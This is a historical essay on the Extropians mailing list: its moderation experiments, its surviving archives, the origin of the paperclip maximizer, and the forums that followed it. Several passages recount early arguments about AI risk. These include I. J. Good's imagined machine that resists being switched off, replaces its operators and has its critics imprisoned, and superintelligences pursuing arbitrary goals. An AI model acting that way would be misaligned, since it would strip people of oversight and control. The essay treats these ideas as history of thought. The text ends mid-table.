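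Members such as Voss and Clemmensen probably already had the worry when they joined the list, and they found people there who disagreed. Hanson's confidence in the police led Bostrom to explain why a lone superintelligence would be different and why its descendants might not restrain it. Forste asked for a counterexample and got one. But the known messages from the 1996 argument come from only about ten people. Agreeing that the danger was real also did not commit anyone to act on it, and Clemmensen still wanted to build the machine within ten years.

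The December 2004 exchange also shows how little the warnings constrained members' work. Corwin had written an essay on the economic value of AI to interest investors in a2i2, the company founded by Voss, who had vowed to die trying to stop machines from displacing people. Corwin set safety aside as unhelpful for "this kind of planning". His essay does not necessarily reflect Voss's views. Yudkowsky told Corwin that he had never seen another AI researcher change a plan for the sake of human survival.

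## How the list argued: rules, moderation and flame wars

Arguments about AI followed the same customs as the list's quarrels over guns and diets. Many members wanted better customs, and in the early 1990s they tried private courts, software that filtered out people they found tiresome, and a market in one another's reputations. None of these lasted, and the Extropy Institute eventually ran the list much as any other list owner would.

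### How a dispute ran

List members replied by copying lines from earlier messages, so one post could quote several older ones. When Finney answered Hanson about Vinge on 7 September 1998, his message quoted Hanson, who was quoting Vinge. Hanson had numbered two problems with Vinge's claim, and Finney put a sentence or two under each, so readers could see what he was disputing. The layout also made it easy to answer an objection by raising a possibility without arguing for it. Under both points Finney wrote only that computers might still make a difference. His main argument, about total computing power, came later in the message.

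Some messages were very long. In the quiet fortnight of 1994, Max More's share of the text was a single message of nearly 11 kilobytes, or roughly 1,800 words, according to the figures Wilson forwarded. People also wrote fast. In September 1998 Vinge quoted with approval a subscriber, Doug Bailey, who apologised for writing his comments in one pass and said he would never have sent them if he had waited to improve them.

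Members expected each other to have read the same books. The welcome message, which the list's manager David McFadzean reposted on 4 October 1996, named a dozen, including Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children* and books by the free-market economists David Friedman and Julian Simon. It quoted Finney, who warned newcomers that the usual answer to a question would be to read the book first, since nobody could make a convincing case for immortality in a page or two. Under the rules, the list was no place for "debating the basics". This spared the regulars from defending cryonics repeatedly, but it also protected some weak assumptions. On nanotechnology, for example, the message recommended two books by Drexler and none by a critic.

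Members often used science fiction in their arguments, though it was not on the reading list. On 13 September 1998 Damien Sullivan described the High Beyond, a region in one of Vinge's novels whose inhabitants make things that nobody elsewhere can copy. He then repeated the passage almost word for word, replacing the High Beyond with "the West". He likewise turned the Great Link, an ocean of merged minds in *Star Trek*, into the "Great Market". Sullivan called this "literary abuse", but he used it to argue that firms and markets were already superhuman.

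A member could challenge an opponent to a bet to settle a question of fact. Timothy May, who co-founded the Cypherpunks, a mailing list on cryptography and privacy, posted to the Extropians for nineteen months until January 1994. In *Extropians Justice*, May (1994) wrote that a challenge usually started a new quarrel about the terms, the judging and who would hold the money. He could remember only one fairly good example, a bet involving Hanson, in which the loser admitted losing and may even have paid.

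Ray Cromwell, who worked on the list's software, agreed that bets worked better in theory than in practice, but thought they could stop two people from contradicting each other endlessly. Metzger would offer to bet a huge sum that his statistic was right, and the other person often went quiet. Since nobody took up the bet, nobody had to find the source of the statistic, and the offer showed only who was willing to risk more money, or to look as if he was, not who was right. Members such as Yudkowsky and den Otter also gave probabilities freely, which risked even less, and Yudkowsky lost nothing by making up a figure of 30 per cent.

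### Private courts

Tom Bell's article *Privately Produced Law* (1991), published in issue 7 of *Extropy*, supplied the theory behind the list's courts. Bell observed that almost everyone in the newly liberated countries of Eastern Europe wanted to privatise farms and steel mills, and suggested privatising law too. He cited the economist Bruce Benson's work on the Kapauku Papuans of West New Guinea, whose customary law protected private property, resolved very complicated conflicts of jurisdiction and included ways to change its own rules.

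On the list, a group with its own law was called a PPL, for privately produced law, and the welcome message promised that anyone could start one. Newstrom described the procedure in February 1999. Each subscriber joined a PPL whose rules they liked. Subscribers who thought somebody was flooding the list or attacking people unfairly complained to their own PPL, which negotiated with the offender's.

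The list also had a common code against insults. Cromwell explained in 1994 that anyone who felt insulted could "press charges" and present evidence, and the offender usually got a warning. After three warnings, the offender lost the right to post for 24 to 72 hours. Cromwell said the code had been necessary because the list was averaging 150 to 300 messages a day, most of them from a handful of people.

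May thought the private justice was the most absurd of the experiments. In *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, May (1997) recalled starting a PPL with himself as its only member. No rule forbade it, so nobody else's judgments bound him. Newstrom, who called himself the list's first paid member, tried to start his own too, but the Institute refused. He kept insisting, citing the promise in the welcome message, and by his own account was "quite a jerk about it". The Institute finally declared itself the default PPL, to which everyone belonged, and required existing PPLs to approve any new one.

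Another of Newstrom's messages, which a subscriber signing as KPJ quoted on 3 March 1999, makes the two stories easier to reconcile. Newstrom wrote that when a trusted friend of the Institute announced the first PPL, the Institute fully approved it, but that when unknown newcomers tried the same and asked how to qualify, nobody had invented a procedure. May, a prominent poster, was possibly the friend. Both men were writing from memory several years later.

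The failure is weaker evidence against Bell's theory than it might seem. In the theory, private courts compromise because fighting is expensive and unhappy customers leave. The list's PPLs had no paying customers, and a quarrel took only their time, so they had little reason to judge fairly. May made roughly this point when he wrote that there was "little or no incentive" for rational judgments. Whatever the PPLs decided, the Institute still controlled the server. KPJ suggested dividing the list into many smaller ones, each under its own PPL, with the main list as a meeting place, but expected the Institute to resist losing power. According to Newstrom, everyone had finally agreed that the Institute should run the list as it saw fit. KPJ answered, "When one removes the opposition one easily gets unanimous consent."

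May blamed the common code for dozens of quarrels, because members filed charges and countercharges and argued endlessly about the verdicts. He called this "law hacking". Cromwell replied, "All true", but said things had settled down once the list began charging a fee and the "big players" left. A Cypherpunks subscriber named Nathan suspected the fee had done more to calm the list than any clever software. He offered to run a mailing list at $10,000 a year, and guessed there would be very few debates about its fairness.

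### Filters, thornes and the fee

The list's early software let members block messages from particular people, or receive only certain topics or authors. A member could still request individual messages from someone he had filtered out. Filtering was gentler than suspension because it hid a person's messages only from members who chose not to see them. But the server did the filtering for everyone, and May recalled that this used a fair amount of processing time, which the subscription fee was partly meant to cover.

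The reputation market was the Hawthorne Exchange, which used a play currency called thornes, named after the member who got most of the code working. Everyone started with some thornes and could buy shares in a person's reputation, a claim about the future or a general topic. In May's example, shares in "crypto anarchy" might start at 15 thornes and later reach 110.

May set out to raise the price of his own reputation. He spent his thornes on shares in himself, then paid $15 in real money for the thornes of a member who wasn't using them and bought more. When he left in January 1994, he had the largest portfolio on the list. There were so few traders that $15 was enough to move the price. In a prediction market, a trader who drives the price too high eventually loses to those who bet against him, because the value of the shares is settled once the prediction comes true or fails. Shares in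 a person never pay out, so the price of May's reputation depended only on what the next buyer would pay.

The rating schemes also took up time they were meant to save. Chislenko and other members devoted much of the list's traffic to how ratings should work, and May thought off-topic posts increased as people probed the systems for weaknesses.

The fee solved the traffic problem too well.

| Period | Messages a day | Who gives the figure |
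|---|---|---|
| When the common code began | 150–300 | Cromwell |
| Late May and early June 1994 | 2 or 3 | Wilson |
| January 1996 | fewer than 1 | May, from friends |
| January 1997 | about 40 | May, from friends |
| August 2000 | about 53 | the archive's index |

The fee cannot be the only reason the list went quiet, because May and the list's founder, Metzger, had both left by early 1994. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, compared a quiet list to an empty bar with a few drunks staring into their beers, and argued that it is much easier to filter a crowded list than to revive an empty one. The dates support his argument. Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Institute, wrote in August 1998 that the list had dropped its fee a little over three years earlier, when it changed to the Majordomo program. That would be about the middle of 1995, which would explain how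 McClellan could find 500 people that year who read the list without having joined the Institute. Yet if May's friends were right, the list was still almost silent in January 1996, and it recovered only by the time the Institute had moved it to a new server and opened the archive.

Cromwell had been planning software with filters, reputations and what he called "personal justice", because he expected the noise to become overwhelming once ordinary people got email. The Extropians instead moved to Majordomo, a simpler program. It could not filter messages for individual subscribers, which Cromwell had complained about when he read the Cypherpunks list. Private law remained a topic, and Sandberg told CryptoCoinsNews that members had discussed how to put it into effect with smart contracts.

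### The owner's rules

By October 1996, when McFadzean reposted the welcome message, the list administrator was the only judge under the "private legal code", and an adjudicator heard appeals. Mike C. (1997) posted the same rules again the following April in *Meta*. Under these rules, a member who felt insulted was supposed to ignore the insult, answer privately or make a formal complaint. Defending his honour in public, or even announcing that he would no longer read the other person's posts, counted as a flame, meaning an abusive or inflammatory message.

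The next version no longer mentioned a private code. On 22 August, Burch (1998) announced in *META* that the Institute owned the list and could remove anyone at any time without notice. As a courtesy, it would normally ask a complainant to identify the message and certify that he had tried in good faith to settle the matter off the list. The Institute would then speak to both sides and either remove the offender or do nothing. The loser could appeal to a panel of Institute members who were not officers or directors, but the Institute chose the panel, and subscribers had no right to insist on this procedure.

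This fits Max More's principles well enough, though it looks like a surrender for a community that distrusted central authority. He had accepted strict communities as long as members could leave, and people could leave an email list by sending one message.

Members still disagreed about what the list was for. In November 2000, after a discussion of mysticism and numerology, Yudkowsky wanted a narrow rule about which topics were appropriate. More (2000), in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, agreed that astrology was out of place but called Yudkowsky's view "overly narrow". He argued that meditation and other practices might be useful and that the list was not limited to science.

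### The gun ban of June 1999

In early June 1999 a few members were sending so many messages about gun rights that the Institute stepped in. Late on 9 June Max More announced that Burch would make a ruling, and that he could suspend anyone who ignored it. Yudkowsky replied "Hear, hear!" within an hour, before Burch had published the ruling.

Burch posted his ruling the next morning. Guns would be off-topic for two weeks from Saturday 12 June, and anyone who raised the subject would lose their subscription for three months. Burch regretted the measure and hoped it would not set a precedent. He compared himself to Cincinnatus, the Roman farmer who took supreme power in an emergency and then gave it back.

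Four days later Lorrey wrote about pistols and ammunition in a thread called "High-tech weaponry". On the evening of 15 June Newstrom posted a series of notices giving the ruling and the dates, one of which quoted Lorrey's offending line. Newstrom told another subscriber, who had asked his friends for their thoughts on gun rights for convicted criminals, that he would miss the man's interesting posts for the next three months.

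Nobody had asked Newstrom to do this, and the Institute was not ready for it. The people he had named appealed. In *Thank you*, written late on 16 June, More (1999) thanked the great majority for their restraint and promised not to back down, but admitted that enforcement was not as simple as it might seem. He defended the ban, arguing that the subject "continually degenerates and puts people off wanting to be on this list". When Burch referred to an "indictment", Newstrom objected that he had only posted to the list, and that Burch was turning ordinary moderation into a court drama.

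On the morning of 18 June, Burch announced that he had decided whom to sanction and that Max More had approved. He told Newstrom, whom the Institute had once refused a PPL, that Newstrom's notices were in the spirit of private law enforcement, like the private prosecutions of English common law. Burch agreed that he and More could do whatever they liked with a private list. But he said that if they used that power unfairly, people would leave and the Institute would lose members and influence, so he had considered what each person knew and intended before he acted. He promised to report the result that evening.

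Burch, with More's help, spent part of a very busy week deciding whether individual emails about guns broke the rule, while the list argued about the ban instead of guns. The ban quieted most members, but only for a while. Gun laws took up a good deal of space again in August 2000, and another outbreak the following January was mild only by the standards of earlier "gun battles", according to Burch (2001) in *META*.

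By then he had given up on expulsion. People whom the Institute removed usually came back with a new address, and screening every newcomer would have been too much work and required prying into their backgrounds. He thought the list suffered from a tragedy of the commons, since each person gained by using it freely and nobody bore the harm of overusing it. New subscribers also restarted old fights because they didn't know how the last one had gone. He advised ignoring offenders and warning newcomers privately. Other political subjects set off similar quarrels, including race and, after the attacks of September 2001, war. An email about race that Bostrom sent in 1996 became a scandal in 2023.

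### Eight messages a day

Posting limits avoid the need to decide who is at fault. Members had tried quotas in the early 1990s, and May listed them among the remedies he considered worse than the problem. Technotranscendence (1999), in *META*, proposed a limit of three messages a day and a maximum length, so that people who replied to everything would have to choose what to answer. Samael objected that he might use up his allowance in the morning and be unable to reply to something better later.

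The Institute later settled on a limit of eight messages a day per person. E. Shaun Russell, who had run the list since October 2000, defended the limit on 28 May 2002. He said one person used to send up to twenty-five messages a day and others regularly reached the high teens. He compared them to people at a conference who talk for hours while hundreds wait. On some days in the past, he said, as few as five people had posted, but now about thirty did.

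Those numbers show that more people were getting a hearing, but they don't measure the quality of the posts. Lee Daniel Crocker argued that frequent posters often write "fluff", and called the limit a poor measure of quality but better than none. A newer member called Dossy thought the list was meant to be a community and saw nothing wrong with the traffic. The rule was easy to enforce, because an administrator only had to count messages, but it did nothing to stop fights in which everyone kept to the eight-message limit.

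### What later forums kept and dropped

Evans and Max More both describe the list's influence in terms of ideas and people, but neither says where the forums its members later founded got their rules. In *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023), Evans, a commentator, traces rationalism (the movement around LessWrong), effective altruism and modern AI philosophy to the list. More, who was there, made a similar claim at Roots of Progress when he wrote of organisations that "grew out of our movement".

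Moderation is the best documented link between the list and LessWrong. In his message of 10 June 1999, Yudkowsky asked for the gun ruling to become a precedent, which Burch had hoped it would not. He argued that as Extropian ideas became better known, the list needed an enforced limit on "non-novel argument about the fundamentals". He was happy to explain things to novices, but not to argue the basics with them. Ten years later he founded LessWrong, and that spring he published "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", an essay urging online communities to defend themselves against bad contributors. LessWrong's moderators still use the phrase. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* describes a "well-kept garden" as the site's constant goal and tells newer users to expect heavier moderation. Yudkowsky may have learned this view from the gun threads, but he is not known to have said that LessWrong's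 rules came from the list.

LessWrong's users also quote each other line by line, state probabilities and send newcomers to a body of shared reading, but these similarities don't show that the habits came from the list. Line-by-line quoting was common across email and Usenet. Betting more plausibly came from the list through Hanson, who wrote about it for *Extropy* and later blogged at Overcoming Bias, where LessWrong began. But he had his own reasons for liking it and would probably have promoted it anyway.

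The later forums did not revive competing courts, and their users cannot buy reputations. LessWrong gives its users karma, a score that rises and falls with other people's votes. Votes can be abused too, and the rules of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, address people who vote on many of a user's contributions simply because that user wrote them. LessWrong also holds new users' comments until a moderator approves them, the kind of screening that Burch thought his volunteers could never manage.

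The EA Forum keeps certain kinds of political post off its front page unless a reader changes the default settings, but the posts remain on the site. Burch did not have this option. The Extropians' server sent every message to every subscriber, so the only choices were to let messages about guns fill everyone's mailbox or to ban them for the whole list.

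## What the surviving archives can show

The Extropians' server sent each message to all subscribers, so hundreds of people once had the list's early arguments on their own computers. Hardly any of that material is public. The public messages begin in July 1996, about five years after Metzger started the list, and survive in several overlapping copies.

### The copies and the dates they cover

On 25 July 1996 More told subscribers that the list had moved to a new server under McFadzean and that posts were "now appearing on the archive", meaning the Institute's own archive at lucifer.com. Nine days later More said the archive had started a couple of weeks before, so the public record begins around 20 July.

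By 2012 the archive site excluded search engines, so none of its posts appeared on Google. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had downloaded what he could find while compiling the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted as lukeprog (2012). Wei Dai used those files to set up a mirror that search engines could read, and on 8 April announced it in a comment under the timeline. Bryan Bishop, a software developer, keeps another copy. The official archive of the successor list, extropy-chat, starts in October 2003, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, by the longtime member Giulio Prisco.

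| Copy | Messages | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| lucifer.com | July 1996 to 2003 | The Institute's original, closed to search engines in 2012 |
| Wei Dai's mirror | July 1996 to 2003 | Open to search engines, with the files on GitHub |
| Bryan Bishop's copy | From July 1996 | Software built many of its pages on 1 November 2002 |
| extropy-chat archive | From October 2003 | The successor list's official archive |
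| Boyd Kane's explorer | From July 1996 | The old list at first, later both lists |

Accounts differ about the length of the gap between the two lists. Kane announced his searchable version in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, where a commenter put the gap at about a year and a half. That is too long, because the old archive contains a post by Yudkowsky from 11 March 2003. If Prisco is right about October, the gap was less than eight months. Someone who had posted to both lists recalled in the same discussion that the old one "ran into technical hiccups" before it moved. Some messages from those months may therefore be lost, or people may have written very few.

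Kane's first version held about 130,000 messages, an average of about 53 a day from July 1996 to March 2003. The index for August 2000 shows the same rate, so there is no sign of a large gap in the middle. After a member pointed him to the extropy-chat archive, he added it, bringing the total to 256,000.

His explorer groups messages by similarity, tags them by keyword and can show everything by one author. It is useful for finding posts but unreliable for counting them, since a keyword tag for AI can miss a message that mentions only Powers or SIs. The author filter is the quickest way to check a claim that someone famous was on the list. Prisco, for example, writes that Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, "lurked, and occasionally participated". The filter can be used to look for his posts, but the archive can't confirm that he lurked, because it doesn't record who read the list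 without posting.

### The missing five years

Members and researchers have given contradictory accounts of whether the private period was archived. In August 1996 More said that no archive of it existed. This seems to conflict with what he told Yudkowsky in June 1999, that he had practically all of it and believed at least a couple of other people did too. Yudkowsky was quoting Newstrom, who had written that the early days "were not archived, and the archives are not published", two claims that can hardly both be true.

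In 1996, More was answering Leitl's request for a web-based archive. None existed, and More could truthfully say so while keeping the messages on his own disk. This resolves most of the apparent contradiction.

Nobody is known to have published a complete archive of the list. In 2006 Finney wrote that much of the discussion had been lost because the original list had a policy of "quasi-secrecy" about its archives, and that it might never be restored. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* also found only partial dumps. "Lost" is probably too strong if More and the others still have their copies, but researchers still can't read the missing discussions.

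Members had posted on the understanding that nobody would copy their messages to outsiders, and Muehlhauser thought that getting everyone's permission would be nearly impossible. He also said the private period ended in 1998. When Wei Dai pointed out that the files included posts from 1996 and 1997, Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. If the 1998 date were right, the whole argument of August and September 1996 would have been confidential.

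Getting each author's permission to publish his own posts would not be enough, because members quoted one another in their replies, so almost any interesting message contained somebody else's words. An editor could cut the quotations, but a reply is often useless without the lines it answers. In 1996 Max More suggested that people could add their most significant old messages to the archive if they quoted others only with consent, though he expected most to find this too much trouble.

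The missing part may be large. Cromwell remembered the list averaging 150 to 300 messages a day at one stage. A year at the lower rate would come to about 55,000 messages, more than two-fifths of the number that survive from 1996 to 2003. But that was a busy time, and by mid-1994 there were only two or three messages a day, so nobody can estimate the total with any confidence.

Some of the thinking from those years survives in the magazine *Extropy*, which ran through the whole private period. Prisco keeps scans of all seventeen issues, though some are not yet searchable. Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads came partly out of the list. But a magazine article contains what its author decided to defend in print, and seldom records who objected first or what the author said before he changed his mind.

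More claimed at Roots of Progress that members were discussing "so many ideas considered advanced and prophetic today" from the early 1990s. This cannot be checked against the surviving archives, though he is one of the few people who could supply the proof. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a similar claim about 1996. Its writer read the archived list and was surprised by how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk was already there. Anyone can check this claim against the archive, and posts by Voss, Bostrom and Clemmensen from that summer support it.

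### Checking a date and a quotation

Some dates in the archive are wrong. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, lists messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because a few senders' computers had the wrong date and the archiving software copied it. A surprising date on a single message is therefore weak evidence of when it was written. The safest check is to find a reply that quotes the message, since the reply's date comes from another computer.

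Time zones can also shift a message's date by a day. Yudkowsky's complaint of 16 June 1999 is stamped in his local time, five hours behind Greenwich. More's answer, on a page built later, is stamped 21:48 on the 16th in Mountain time, although he lived in California. It was already the 17th in London. These differences matter when two people posted the same idea within hours of each other.

The third trap is that reposting can obscure when an argument first appeared. Hanson's page of fifteen posts he selected from the Vinge debate is separate from the list's own archive, so readers can compare the wording. One of Finney's posts there, on whether humans can understand posthumans, is dated 7 September 1998, but Finney notes at the top that he had already sent it to the list on 21 July. Citing the September date as the argument's first appearance would place it seven weeks too late.

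### Who first wrote about paperclips

The paperclip maximizer, the machine in Bostrom's 2003 paper that turns everything into paperclips, is a good test of these methods. In a January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky and Sandberg each said that he himself may have thought of it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

Most people learned of the paperclip example from Bostrom, who uses it twice in the paper. He first uses it to show that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, and later to show what a big mistake by well-meaning programmers could lead to. He cites Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody for the example.

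LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* has credited the idea to different sources over time. Its edit history shows that it first named Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and finally Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* keeps the last attribution. Because users edit these pages, the pages record what users believed, and the question of credit has to be settled from dated documents.

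The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in Yudkowsky's post of 11 March 2003, where he described the sort of hostile AI he worried about as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the same thread he gave a more technical example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that maximises reward within limits on time and program length. Bostrom presented his paper about four and a half months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and it appeared on his website within a few days of the conference.

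This shows that Yudkowsky was the first to use the example in public, as far as the surviving record goes, but not that he invented it. Bostrom must have written his paper before the conference, perhaps before March, and the two men were reading each other's work and may have talked. Yudkowsky also mentions the paperclips without explanation, either because he expected readers to recognise them from an earlier source or because he just chose a dull household object to make his point.

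Yudkowsky remembers an earlier message, probably on the Extropians list or SL4, in which he described losing control of an AI's goals and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, and nobody is known to have collected the money. Searches of the Extropians archive and of SL4's roughly 21,000 messages have found nothing before March 2003, and the first discussion on SL4, in June 2004, treats the idea as familiar.

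Both archives cover the years in question, so a failed search is stronger evidence here than it would be for an idea from 1993. But the search could have missed a message that spelled the word differently or described the molecules without calling them paperclips, and it doesn't cover private emails or conference remarks. Sandberg's claim depends entirely on something the search would have missed. None of his known posts dated before March 2003 mentions paperclips, but he and Bostrom knew each other, and he could have suggested the example in conversation. His memory is the only evidence for this, just as Yudkowsky's is the only evidence for the lost message.

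Yudkowsky's account of what the example means also differs from Bostrom's. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. According to LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky says he had in mind a different failure, now called inner misalignment, in which people try to give the AI one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. For that reason, the page now refers to molecular squiggles. The March 2003 post offers little support for his account. "Manufacturing" paperclips sounds more like Bostrom's factories than like tiny molecules, and the phrase doesn't indicate how the AI came by its goal. If Yudkowsky already had inner misalignment in mind, the evidence would be in the message he could not find.

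The reasoning behind the example is older than either text. In August 1996, Clemmensen had already described a machine that destroys humanity as a side effect of gathering matter, and had added that almost any goal would lead it to do this. The 2003 version added a harmless object, which made it clear that the machine was not acting out of malice.

### Earlier writers

Muehlhauser's timeline makes it possible to look for earlier versions of the list's other arguments. It covers 1863 to 1993 and begins with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who urged people to destroy every machine before machines became their masters. Several positions that members defended as their own have close predecessors in the timeline.

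| Position on the list | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1998: build a superintelligence and let it find the right goals | I. J. Good, 1982: build the machine first, then ask it to solve the philosophical problems |
| Bostrom, 1998: choose what the machine wants, since nobody can outwit it | Good, 1970: watch the machine's "motivation", since it could stop people switching it off |
| Yudkowsky, 1998: hurry, because other dangers are growing | Moravec, 1988: a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving viruses, asteroids and the like |
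| Bostrom, 1998: a single power will probably end up in charge | Cade, 1966: the race to build such machines ends in one supreme authority |
| Yudkowsky, 1998: a machine told to protect people might torment them for ever | Jack Williamson, 1947: robots ordered to guard people from harm lobotomise those who resist |

Good's 1970 passage is more detailed than most of what list members wrote on the subject. He imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, choosing older men who do not fear for their jobs, and gets them good pay. It then replaces them with robots and has its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He also proposed an association to study the problem, thirty years before Yudkowsky founded one.

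A member who posted an idea after someone else had published it did not necessarily borrow it. Moravec's book was on the list's recommended reading, so Yudkowsky very probably knew the argument for hurrying, and members often mentioned science fiction. It is less likely that many had read Cade. When Wei Dai doubted that the research was worth the time, Muehlhauser replied that, among other reasons, it could show how often people reach such conclusions independently. If several people did, the list's members deserve less credit for originality, but the conclusions gain a little support.

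The timeline cannot settle what was new on the list. Muehlhauser called it incomplete, and it stops two years after the list began. He left out ideas that did not concern AI as a possible catastrophe, including Hanson's work on the wages of uploads. Bostrom's argument that an agent with a clear top goal would refuse to change it is also missing, though Muehlhauser may simply not have found it. The list's more certain contribution was that members challenged each other's arguments. Good published his warning about the power switch and moved on, while Bostrom had to defend his plan against Brown and Yudkowsky for months. The archives preserve all the objections and concessions, with their dates.

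### The email of 1996

Searching the archives can show who proposed an idea first, but it can also turn up messages their writers regret. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote to the list about whether it was wise to state opinions in a deliberately offensive way. His example was a crude statement that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he thought it was true, and he used a racial slur to explain how most people would hear it.

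On 9 January 2023 he published the email himself with an apology, because he had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email, called the slur repulsive, and said he had apologised within a day of sending it. He wrote that the question of whether genes play any part in differences between groups was outside his field, and he left it to others.

Bostrom's apology drew as much anger as his 1996 email. Critics thought he had taken back the words but not the claim, when he was too old to plead youth. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs the EA Forum, condemned what he had written. Some of the forum's users defended him, arguing that a philosopher should be able to decline to judge a scientific question outside his expertise. That defence is weaker because he had already judged the question in the email, and an apology for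 asserting something on poor grounds should at least say that the grounds were poor. Oxford investigated, and Bostrom reported in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

Publishing the email broke no promise. The rule against copying posts ended when the archive opened, and More had announced the archive on the list. Bostrom's message presumably dates from after that, since someone found it by searching the public files. But in 1996, people had to know about a public archive to find it. Dai made the posts searchable in 2012, after asking whether anyone saw a reason not to and getting one reply, which was about the dates. Kane's explorer later let users call up one person's messages in seconds. Each step helped historians but also exposed people a little more than they could have expected when they wrote.

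The old rule still protects members who said foolish things in 1993, but not those who joined later, often when very young. Yudkowsky, for example, was sixteen when the archive opened.

It would be inconsistent to praise Bostrom for his insight in September 1996 about AIs conspiring against people and dismiss another message from the same year as too old to count. Both messages are evidence of what he thought then, but his apology and later work are better evidence of what he thinks now. Similarly, Yudkowsky's 1998 remarks about leaving humanity's fate to superintelligences are evidence of what he thought at the time, but he has long since rejected them.

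Most of the 2,000 or so people in the archive never became public figures. There is good reason to name Clemmensen or Musick when they made an argument about AI before better-known writers did, but much less reason to name a little-known member for what he wrote about religion or guns during a quarrel in 1999. The question is harder for the private years, because the writers were explicitly promised privacy. More and the others who kept copies could give them to a library on condition that it opens them only after several decades, which would protect most of the writers and still preserve the messages.

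## How the list declined and where its debates moved

From 1998 on, members announced a series of new lists on the Extropians list. Most of their founders kept posting to Extropians but wanted a separate place for discussions that were hard to have there.

The Institute made the first attempt to move some of the debate elsewhere, telling subscribers in May 1998 that it planned to split the list in two. Extropians-Open would allow every topic, including "the basics". Extropians-Select would be for Institute members, who could discuss ideas in depth and plan how to spread them. Subscribers would stay on the open list by default. It is unclear whether Select ever started, because the public archive continues as a single list but a members-only list would probably not appear there.

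### Lists for narrower purposes

In September 1998, den Otter called for a research facility to "uplift" humans. Within about a day, Mitchell Porter responded by creating superint, a list on the nature of superintelligence "and how it might be achieved". Den Otter recommended also joining his preferred list, transtopia, because superint was technical and transtopia was about surviving the singularity. Neither replaced the Extropians list, and Porter was still bringing his ideas there in February 2001. In *Six theses on superintelligence*, Porter (2001) divided the problem into a general theory of how minds improve themselves, which he assigned to computer science, and the "problem of the initial conditions", which he called ethical and political.

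Yudkowsky wanted less talk and more work, and on 5 April 1999 he announced a list for Singularitarians, people trying to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked subscribers not to post before 11 April, but his charter for the list gives the launch as "Sunday, March 11th". That must be a slip for 11 April, which was a Sunday, because 11 March was a Thursday and had already passed.

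He repeated three complaints about the Extropians: they said too little about what to do now, nobody in the discussion had the resources to do anything, and there were too many bad posts. He planned to choose the new list's members himself. He hoped for internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and since the movement had more brains than money, he was prepared to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Most posts were to be announcements. A member could publish an article, and the author could answer a response to it, but after that the argument had to move to the Extropians or wait a week for a full counter-article. A few days later, in *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he was thinking of sending the Extropians a weekly summary with the names removed.

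The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but Yudkowsky sent all other such discussion to the Extropians list. This is a reasonable rule for a working group. May had observed in 1996 that a quiet list can still be useful if its members share a project, while quiet social lists usually die. But people disagreed about whether anyone should carry out this project. Only weeks earlier, Bostrom and den Otter had been arguing on the Extropians list about what a Power might do to people. The new list had almost no place for their objections, though Yudkowsky kept answering them on the old one.

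By 2 April 2000, the date of a message about a *Washington Post* article, Yudkowsky was running a third kind of list, called SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had invented to measure how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The list welcomed debate that started from an advanced point. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that it avoided "rehashing the basics". He had asked the Extropians for much the same rule during the gun quarrel of June 1999. Curlie, a web directory, quotes the list's requirement that a post offer at least one of intelligence, fun, importance and future shock.

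The separation was friendly, and the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first live chat. Several of the old arguments continued on SL4 in the following years. Yudkowsky had his exchange with Corwin there about programs that run away. In 2004 Bostrom told the list that he had finished an essay he had begun in 2001 on how evolution could lead advanced beings to a dystopia. Michael Wilson, a subscriber, thanked him for covering much of what Wilson had been trying to say.

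Other lists served particular regions. In *NWExtropians*, Russell (2000) invited people around Vancouver, Seattle and Portland to arrange meetings. According to Sandberg, the Swedish transhumanists' first serious flame war practically broke their list, omega. He thought noisy lists survived quarrels better because people who could not stand the noise had already left. If he was right, the quiet lists that members joined for better discussion were also more vulnerable to quarrels.

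### From lists to blogs

SL4 was still an email list, so a long argument had to be spread across messages that were hard to find once newer ones arrived. In 1998 Hanson had to pick out fifteen posts from the Vinge debate by hand to make it readable. When he and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on Overcoming Bias in 2008, each post had its own address and comments, and later posts could link to it instead of repeating it. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's book reprints the series with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

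LessWrong added voting in 2009, which did part of what the Extropians had wanted their rating schemes to do. LessWrong's early readers came from Overcoming Bias, SL4 and the Extropians list, among other places. In the early 2010s, a member who compared the forums found LessWrong about a thousand times as active as SL4, which had been dead for some time.

### How far the list declined

The message numbers in the archives give a rough measure of traffic on both Extropian lists, if the numbers run in sequence without large gaps. The last row instead uses Kane's total of 256,000 messages for the two lists and assumes that his collection ends in about 2025.

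| Period | Messages a day | Messages a year |
|---|---|---|
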